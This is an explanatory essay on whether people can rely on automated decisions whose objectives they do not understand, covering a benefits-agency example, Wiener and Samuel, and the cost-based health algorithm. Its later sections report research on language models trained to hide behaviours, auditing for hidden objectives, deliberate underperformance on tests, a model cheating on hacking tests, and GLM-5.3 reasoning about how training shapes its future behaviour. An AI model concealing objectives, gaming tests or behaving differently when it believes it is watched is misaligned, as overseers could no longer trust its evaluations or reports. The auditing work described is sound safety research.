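# Relying on automated decisions without understanding their objectives: the power to refuse and meaningful human control

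## What it means to rely on an automated decision, and to refuse one

Public bodies, companies and armies use software to make or propose decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a loan or a job interview, which diagnosis a doctor considers, and what a weapon fires at. The people who use such software can usually say what its designers built it to do. They are often much less sure what goal it serves in practice, because much of it learned its behaviour from data and nobody wrote that behaviour down. One could insist that people act only on decisions whose purpose they understand, or let them act without that understanding provided they can reject whatever they cannot tolerate. The question of whether a power to reject is enough goes back at least to Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science* by the mathematician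 who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

### Automated decisions and their objectives

An automated decision is an outcome that affects someone and that a machine either sets or proposes in a form people usually accept. A spam filter works alone. When a bank employee reads a computer's credit assessment and then grants a loan, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the decision partly automatic. But if the employee lacks the time, context or skill to do anything except approve what the computer has prepared, the decision differs from the spam filter's mostly in form.

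The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using a tool to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS does not count every recommendation system as automated decision-making, but it wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is acting alone and to arrange their oversight accordingly. Software that applies fixed rules without AI can also make automated decisions.

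An invented case helps define the remaining terms. A benefits agency uses software that compares income records, household data and past claims, and proposes stopping 10,000 payments each month. A caseworker confirms or rejects each proposal. In 9,700 cases, stopping the payment is acceptable, though there may be small mistakes that the agency can correct later. The other 300, or 3%, would wrongly leave a household without income. Nobody at the agency knows in advance which 300 they are.

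The agency's specified objective, the goal its designers wrote down or trained the system towards, is to find households that are no longer entitled to payment. The effective objective is the goal that best accounts for what the system does, and it may be different. Suppose that in the agency's old files, households that had lost their entitlement also tended to have missing or contradictory paperwork. Software trained on those files might in effect flag households for disordered paperwork. Most of its proposals would still be sound, but the errors would fall on people who are entitled to their money and bad at forms. Disordered paperwork would then be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. An effective objective is a description that observers fit to the software's behaviour, and it doesn't imply that the software has desires or awareness.

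This kind of gap can arise without any programming error. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe how it arises in robots that learn. In reinforcement learning, a developer or user defines a signal that is only a proxy for the task, and the system uses trial and error to find the behaviour that maximises it. More advanced systems also generate their own sub-goals while pursuing the assigned task. The designers' general heuristics govern how a system forms these sub-goals but don't determine which ones it forms.

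### Reliance, and where it stops

To rely on a decision is to act on it without working out the answer afresh. An agency that investigated all 10,000 households from scratch would be using its software only to draw up a list, and would hardly be relying on it. If caseworkers instead glance at a score and click "confirm", the agency relies on the software almost completely. Most real arrangements fall between these two, and the degree of reliance depends more on what caseworkers do each day than on what the procedure manual requires.

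An intolerable decision is one that the people responsible or affected would not accept whatever its average benefits. Not every wrong decision is intolerable. The agency makes a mistake if it stops a payment to a household with two good salaries a month too early, but if it leaves a family with nothing to buy food, no saving elsewhere makes up for it. A system can serve its purpose very well overall and still produce intolerable decisions. Van Lier and colleagues make this point against simply maximising alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and human values, because a closely aligned system can still learn something unacceptable. They think full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice, so they ask when the remaining failures are acceptable. They compare the problem to designing a playground, where the builder cannot prevent falls but can keep them short and the ground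 soft. The benefits agency might similarly limit the harm from a bad decision by making an emergency payment within a day.

The power to refuse is the ability to notice an unacceptable decision and stop or undo it in time. Each part of this ability can fail separately. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but as the EDPS points out, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members could not have stopped the problems even if they had understood them all. In other cases, people have the authority to stop a decision but don't know that it is wrong. It would help if software referred doubtful cases to them, such as a claim where official records contradict the declared income,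 but the EDPS lists the belief that systems will reliably do this as a common mistake about oversight. A system can be badly wrong about a household without registering any uncertainty, and so have no reason to refer the case.

Some designers try to secure the power to refuse with an absolute rule. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for ranking households that may receive humanitarian aid, adopts the principle that software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". People also set the weights in the ranking and can read them directly. The rule is sensible, and the benefits agency already satisfies it because no payment stops until a caseworker has confirmed the proposal. Whether the rule makes the 300 households safer depends on what the caseworkers notice, how many justified stops they reject, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

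### Who does the refusing

The caseworker discussed so far is one of at least three parties who may refuse a decision, and these parties know different things at different times.

The operator, here the agency and its staff, can refuse a decision before it takes effect. Operators see the file and the software's proposal for each of thousands of cases. They also have targets to meet, and if they wrongly confirm a proposal, somebody else loses an income.

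The affected person is in nearly the opposite position. A mother whose payment is about to stop knows whether her household has other money, which may be the fact missing from the file. But she normally learns of the decision after the agency has made it, so she has to refuse it by objecting or appealing. That helps only if someone answers before the rent is due. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which reproduces the guidance of an EU expert group, also treats a broader right as key to user autonomy, the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal or similarly significant effects.

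The public refuses whole classes of automated decisions in advance, through law. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called on states to prohibit weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. A legislature that passes such a ban does not need to catch individual bad decisions as they happen. But it cannot tell the 300 wrongful stops from the 9,700 acceptable ones, so it can only set conditions for all 10,000 or forbid the practice.

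These parties can disagree about what is intolerable. An agency under pressure to save money might accept 300 wrongful stops a month as a regrettable consequence of running the system, but none of the 300 households would. The reassurance that "we can always override it" is therefore incomplete until it is clear who has the power to override.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe a person's position by reference to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons this way. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so with no human input at all. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies the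 labels to AI systems in general and adds a fourth, "human in command", for people who determine how a system functions at a high level. Transferred to the benefits agency, they look like this:

| Label | What the person does | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves or rejects each decision | A reviewer confirms or rejects every proposed stop |
| On the loop | Watches the running system and may intervene | A supervisor follows the flow of stops and can halt it |
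| Out of the loop | Takes no part while the system runs | Payments stop without anyone at the agency looking |
| In command | Determines what the system does overall | The director decides which benefits the software covers |

The labels are less settled than the table suggests. In the EU guidance, a human on the loop intervenes during the design cycle and monitors the system's operation, a looser role than standing by to override an attack. The guidance also says that intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) notes that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons also counts weapons under human supervision as "autonomous weapon systems". Datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, warns that the labels are not equivalent.

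A more serious weakness is that a label gives a person's place in the process but leaves out whether the person can change anything. Human Rights Watch recognized this early and counted weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous weapons" if the supervision was so limited that the human might as well have been absent. A reviewer with eight seconds per file is in the loop by any definition, but might as well be absent too. Under European data protection law, a decision counts as "solely" automated when it lacks meaningful human intervention, the subject of a Dutch regulator's consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). "Meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, is another attempt to name what the loop labels leave out.

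### Wiener's argument

Wiener adapted the 1960 article from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and therefore always remains open to human interference. The argument does not require machines to be cleverer than people.

Wiener concedes that people can perhaps, in principle, understand every element of any machine they make. But nothing guarantees that they can do so in less time than the machine takes to act. Machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks when he wrote, so people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished, when their criticism would be too late to matter. He gives the example of a driver who sees the danger, but whose car hits the wall before he can react.

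Learning makes the delay worse. Wiener described game-playing programs that reviewed past games and changed the weight they gave to factors such as the value or mobility of pieces. In checkers (draughts), such a program could play markedly better than its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, but its designer and operator no longer had an effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reached its conclusions.

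Wiener observed that human action works by feedback, in which people act, see the result and correct themselves. A means of stopping a machine is therefore not enough, because the people who hold it may lack the information they need to know when to use it. People without that information resemble a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who no longer has a reliable sense of the body's position. Such a patient is as unable to stand up as someone who is paralysed. A caseworker who has a "reject" button but sees only the software's score is in much the same condition.

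Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The example is odd in an argument about speed, but it is useful because six months is plenty of time to switch off a factory. The machinery followed its instructions, so the specified and effective objectives were the same. But output was a poor proxy for what the owner wanted, and the owner had no timely sign that making more bottles had stopped serving that goal.

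In the article's best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, treat this as an early version of the problem of giving machines the right objectives. Like many others, they shorten the quotation and leave out its condition. In the full sentence, Wiener calls for this certainty when we cannot interfere with a machine because its action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". He did not say that people who can interfere in time, and have the data to do it well, may manage with less certainty, but the sentence leaves room for that view.

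An earlier book, Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), is stricter. It holds that people must understand a machine before relying on its decisions, and that a later veto is no substitute. Wiener describes a decision-making machine that cannot learn as completely literal-minded and warns, "Woe to us if we let it decide our conduct", unless we have examined the laws of its action beforehand and know that it will act on principles acceptable to us. A machine that can learn need not decide as we would have decided, or as we would find acceptable. Wiener extends the warning to organisations that use people as cogs, arguing that whatever serves as an element in a machine is an element in the machine. This would include a caseworker who confirms every automated decision.

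The two positions still have defenders. *Understanding* (2026), on the assurance of critical engineering systems, is close to the stricter one. It proposes that people who approve a high-consequence system should explain why they understand it well enough to make that decision, in a form others can challenge. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives more weight to the ability to interfere. As long as people fully control an opaque system, they can usually constrain it or turn it off when it does something unexpected. Security staff who use an opaque program to flag possible threats can still discard a strange result, but no one has that chance if the same program is built into a weapon that attacks on its own.

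These views conflict less than they appear to, because refusing also takes some understanding. The caseworker can refuse without knowing why the software picked a household, but she has to know whether the household has anything else to live on. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener accepted a version of this. He did not want to ride in a new self-regulating car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree, which is an easy danger to recognise. Wiener also judged "fail-safe" devices legitimate against a danger people already understand but of very little value against one they have not recognised, and a power to refuse has the same limit.

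### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who wrote IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. In the passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

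Samuel was right about where a learning program's behaviour comes from. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how he explained his checkers program in terms of one overall goal, a position in which the opponent has no legal move, and subgoals that marked progress towards it. The program never acquired a goal beyond checkers. His point still helps correct talk of machines that "want" things. When the benefits software singles out disordered paperwork, it does so because of the old files, the training target and the people who chose both.

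But Wiener's main claim was about what people can know in time, which the reply does not address. A programmer may specify every rule that produces a program's subsidiary intentions and still be unable to predict them. Samuel's program beat him quite early on, which could hardly have happened if he had foreseen all its moves. The word "subsidiary" hides this difficulty, because a subgoal that follows strictly from the programmer's instructions can be one the programmer never thought of and would have rejected.

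Samuel did not change his mind. In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, who edited Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) called the later Wiener's concern with the dangers of automation an "almost paranoid obsession", found the fears largely unjustified, and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. On this last point, the two men agreed more than Samuel acknowledged. Wiener had written that one motive for automating is the wish to shift a dangerous decision onto a device that seems objective but cannot be fully understood, and he considered this an evasion. Both men held people responsible. Samuel also seems to have thought that tracing the machine's intentions back to its programmer removed the danger, but this is not true for the benefits agency. Its programmers could hand over all the code and training data and still be unable to say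 which 300 households will lose their income next month.

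## Judging whether a good record is enough when the objective is not understood

A benefits agency that cannot say what goal its software serves in practice can still count how often the software is right. If the agency reviews a sample of past cases and finds that 97% of the software's proposals to stop benefits were acceptable, that is a better record than many things people rely on have. The value of that record depends on what the agency counted as right, which is easy to overlook when the figure is high.

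### The case for relying on the record

The best examples of relying on something without understanding it come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though the reasons it works remain uncertain. Relying on convincing explanations, meanwhile, has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Human experts often can't explain their judgements either. A clinician may adjust a treatment to a patient's age and other illnesses without being able to describe the associations behind that decision. So if a diagnostic program makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives,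 choosing a less accurate one because people can understand how it works means that some patients go undiagnosed.

Holding automated decisions to the standard used for drugs would require more than an accuracy figure calculated from old files. A good drug trial measures an outcome that patients care about, compares the drug with existing treatment, and supports its use only for particular conditions, while the accuracy figure does none of these things.

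Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend reliance on opaque medical software with a theory called computational reliabilism. People are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. More exactly, the next set of results must be more likely to be trustworthy than it would be if an unreliable process had produced the earlier good results by luck. Take a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can find evidence of its reliability without following the calculation:

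- developers have compared its output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- they have checked that the results do not depend on some poor simplification in the model;
- similar programs have a history of success and failure that people can consult;
- experts in the field have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against the usual remedy for opacity, which is to build a second program that displays how the opaque one works. A doctor who looks at the second program's heatmap or decision tree has to trust that it represents the first program correctly. But the second program might leave out a relevant variable or group cases misleadingly, and the doctor is no more able to check it than the first.

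They don't think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first and accept the algorithm's result. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear. They discuss the gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

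Reliabilism has a more basic weakness for anyone worried about intolerable decisions. A system can be right "most of the time" and still make 300 wrongful stops a month, and doing better than luck is a low standard. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism can do without it. Their *Response to our reviewers* lists the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency first among the worries the commentators shared.

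### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, had already reached a similar view of after-the-fact explanations but drawn the opposite conclusion. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation can even reproduce a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model works. For example, criminal history and age are correlated with race in American data, so the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could predict a model's outputs quite well even if the model never uses race. Rudin proposes using an interpretable model from the start, with its form restricted so that people can see how it reaches a result.

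One way to produce such a model is to penalise complexity. The computer searches for the set of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The designer chooses λ. If it is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. An algorithm called CORELS solved this problem for criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and found three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On the Broward County data these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, Rudin points out, more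 than half of the COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. (The figure is about 73% if mistakes are independent of each other.)

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of missed payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing what was wrong with the data and fixing it. Interpretable models also help people who have to combine the software's output with other facts. For example, the COMPAS risk score used in courts does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

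This case is strong for a benefits agency. Its data are structured, and if the software were a scorecard that added two points for each missing document, a caseworker reading it could see that it was detecting disordered paperwork. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, organisations should not deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even that would force the agency's supplier to try building an interpretable model.

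Rudin's evidence is weaker for software that works with images or language. She argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but nobody has written a rule list that can do what a large language model does. A model that everyone can read may also predict the wrong thing. The three Florida rules predict arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. Being able to read the rules makes this problem easier to debate, but someone still has to ask whether arrest is an acceptable stand-in for reoffending.

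### How a good record can mislead

A track record compares a system's past outputs with some standard. When that standard is the same proxy that the designers trained the system on, a high score shows only that the training worked. Wiener's bottle factory, which was programmed to maximize production, would have had excellent production figures until it went bankrupt from making more bottles than it could sell.

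The record also comes from past conditions, which may include the practice the system is about to change. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was correct in the hospital's data because doctors normally sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could do without intensive care would have removed the reason the prediction was correct.

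Equipment can have a similar effect. Rudin says Zech and colleagues noticed that their network for reading X-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine and nothing medical. Such a network can perform well until a hospital buys new machines. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter that described the air as good when several other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. The model was proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the fires were unlike anything in its training data.

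A random audit can miss rare failures. If 3% of the agency's stops are wrongful, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 5% chance of finding none, and that chance is higher when failures are rarer. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. So after 1,000 clean cases, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 30 households a month at an agency that proposes 10,000 stops a month. This calculation also assumes that next month's cases resemble the sample.

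Failures can also be concentrated in one group, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 proposals concern households with disordered paperwork, and that 270 of the 300 wrongful stops are among them. The software is then right 73% of the time for these households and 99.7% of the time for everyone else, and the agency can still truthfully report 97% overall.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

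A health algorithm widely used in the United States suggests that ordinary care is not enough to avoid these problems. American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs additional appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a typical one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

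The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. The specified objective was to find people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending.

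Obermeyer and colleagues had something that outside investigators seldom get, namely the algorithm's inputs, outputs and training target together with what later happened to the patients. Their test was simple. If the score *R* treats the two groups alike, Black and White patients with the same score should have the same average outcome *Y*:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The algorithm came close to passing when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it failed badly when the outcome was health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

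The two results are compatible because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include practical barriers to care and how doctors and Black patients interact. Predicting cost more accurately would therefore have reproduced the unfairness more precisely. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would also have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity.

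To see how much the fault mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a version in which sicker Black patients replaced healthier White ones until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the automatic threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target, and tested them on patients they had left out of the training data. The table shows who scored in the top 3%.

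| Training target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm predicts the other algorithms' targets reasonably well, so a buyer comparing accuracy figures would have had little reason to worry about the choice of target. Yet that choice nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group.

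The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same sample, inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new target is still a proxy, because the programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most from it, and everyone involved assumed that these are the sickest.

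The hospital's doctors had a say in which patients were enrolled, but this made little difference to the share who were Black. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the paper's test does not distinguish this gap from chance. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so the doctors may not be solely responsible for the result.

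### Finding out what a system aims at

The easiest step is to read the specification and find out what the developers trained the system to predict. In the hospital's case, the answer was cost. The agency should ask its supplier whether the software learned from households that had lost their entitlement or from households whose payments caseworkers had stopped, because the second group includes households whose payments were stopped by mistake. The inputs are also worth checking. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health-cost case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a score identifies.

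The next step is to compare outcomes with the real goal, using a measurement that does not come from the training target. This need not take a huge sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method for spotting a distorted target and tests it on the health-cost data with 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. A benefits agency could fully investigate a few hundred randomly chosen households. It should include some that the software did not flag, since otherwise it will find only the households flagged by mistake and not the ones the software missed.

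The agency can then test the software on cases, invented if necessary, where the goal and the suspected proxy call for different decisions. It could submit an entitled household with chaotic records and an unentitled one with immaculate records. If the software flags only the entitled household, its effective objective is closer to checking paperwork than to checking entitlement. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, describe a similar experiment in which two patient profiles differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a complex concept such as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

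These steps work for any software. With language models, which produce text and can act through other programs, people can also ask the model for reasons.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A model's account of itself is more text from the same system, and training can change it separately from the behaviour it describes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately demonstrated this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that merely contains the expected test answers. At first, the models' answers often revealed the behaviour when they were asked about it. After further training against revealing it, their answers did so far less often, but the behaviour stayed the same.

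Models can also admit to faults they do not have, which happened often when the investigators altered a model's internal activity to try to make it more honest. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained these models to conceal their objectives, so the results do not show that ordinary models do the same. They do mean that a denial is weak evidence and that a confession needs checking against behaviour. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tries to make the answers more useful by training models to report their hidden objectives. This can reveal what the objective is, whereas simple detectors that read a model's internal activity only indicate whether it has one.

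Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, but how much this reveals probably depends on the task. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes problems that a model can solve only by working through them in writing from simpler ones, such as recognising an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, where the explanation is only a learned habit. In the simpler cases, the explanation could disappear, or presumably change, without affecting the answer.

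Reading a model's reasoning can still reveal things that scores would not show. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, based on transcripts of standard tests of a model with freely downloadable weights. Without being prompted, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training, for instance that misbehaving now could make misbehaviour more likely in future. It appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could reason the same way, behaving well while it believed it was being trained and differently afterwards. A record collected during training or testing would then be a poor guide to what the model does in use. Højmark and Newman did not show that GLM-5.3 behaves this way, only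 that it sometimes produces the kind of reasoning such behaviour would require.

OpenAI has published similar examples from an internal model during training. In some, the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it considered this possibility and went ahead anyway. Another account from OpenAI suggests that written reasoning can also become harder to interpret. By the end of one kind of training, some models reasoned so elaborately about what a test might reward that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

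A model can score well on a test without using the skills being tested. When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, the model reached correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Anyone who looked only at the answers would have credited the model with skills it had not used.

### Auditing for hidden objectives

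If reading the specification, testing behaviour and asking questions all leave doubt, auditors can try to inspect the model itself. Marks and colleagues tested this approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked teams who did not know the objective to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded. In another 2025 audit, Taylor and colleagues looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests, and access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to find them.

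Human teams are scarce and cannot play the same game twice. In AuditBench, another AI model investigates. It questions the target model at some length and then submits ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues count the audit as a success if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a third model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format.

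Tools for looking inside the model did less well overall but sometimes helped a great deal. One model had a hidden tendency to criticise AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. With the model that faked its solutions to programming tests, the same tool turned up relevant evidence, features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and did not form the right hypothesis.

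Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. It averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better. But the researchers had implanted each behaviour by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually. Auditors of a real system also don't know beforehand whether there is something to find. For now, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a system has no hidden objective, though discovering one is very informative.

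### Which evidence is enough for which decision

People can reasonably rely on a record alone if it measures what they care about, comes from conditions like those in which the system will be used, and contains enough cases to reveal the failures they could not tolerate. If the record falls short in one of these respects, they also need some understanding of the system, and the kind they need depends on the shortfall. If the record may not measure what they care about, they need to know what the system was trained to target. If conditions are about to change, they need to know which features of the data the system depends on, and a readable model is the most direct way to find out.

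| Kind of decision | Example | Evidence that supports reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes come to light quickly and cost little | Filtering spam | A recent count of errors |
| Mistakes are serious, but people can measure the real outcome and failures are common enough to count | Detecting skin cancer in images | A trial against that outcome where the system will be used, with results for each group of patients, repeated when conditions change |
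| Mistakes are serious and the data consist of meaningful facts about people | Benefits, credit, bail | The same evidence, a check of the training target, and a readable model unless a black box is measurably better |
| Intolerable failures are too rare to count, or the system may behave differently under test | A language model running important software by itself | No record is enough; people also need evidence about the system's objective, and until they have it they should give the system a narrower task |

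The row on skin cancer differs from the view of Rudin, who would want an interpretable model there too if one performed as well. It is closer to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides. The review finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

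Narrowing the task can also mean limiting the kind of statement a system makes. *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) proposes that opaque machines should only describe, in terms people can verify, and leave evaluation to humans. A camera system could label a man "solitary" and "loitering", but a person would have to decide whether he was suspicious. The benefits software could likewise report that two payslips are missing without concluding that the household has lost its entitlement. This restriction is sensible, and it would have revealed early on that the software's decisions depended on paperwork. But the health algorithm shows that a verifiable description can still be misused. Anyone can check future cost a year later, and the harm came from treating it as a measure of need.

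By this standard, the agency's 97% does not yet justify relying on its software to stop payments. The agency has not established what the software learned to predict, and it has no separate figures for households with disordered records. It could find out both without understanding every calculation the software makes.

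## Working out what a power to refuse can make up for

Finding out what the benefits software learned to predict would cost the agency time and money, and its director might answer that the agency can do without. A caseworker confirms every stop, so no household loses its income unless a person lets it happen. Set out in steps, the director's argument is this:

1. What matters about an automated decision is whether people can tolerate the outcome, whatever objective produced it.
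2. People can recognise an intolerable outcome without knowing the objective.
3. People who recognise an intolerable outcome can stop it.
4. So people who can refuse decisions can rely on a system without knowing its objective.

Sometimes this is plainly right. A writer whose phone corrects her spelling doesn't know the software's objective and has no reason to care, because she sees each wrong word, knows what she meant and deletes it. She can recognise the harm, it appears in time for her to act, she can stop it, and it isn't spread over so many corrections that each one looks harmless. The argument needs all four conditions, and premises 2 and 3 assume them.

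### How each assumption can fail

Suppose the tax records credit a mother with wages that another woman of the same name earned. The software proposes stopping her benefit, and a caseworker who reads the file carefully confirms the proposal because the file shows an income above the limit. The caseworker cannot recognise the harm from the file. Unfairness can be even harder to spot than error, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats detecting both as the overseer's task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often adopt a system because it is meant to decide better than human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

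A veto also applies only to what the machine proposes. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need never flagged patients with low scores for a doctor to consider, however sick they were, so no one had a decision to reject.

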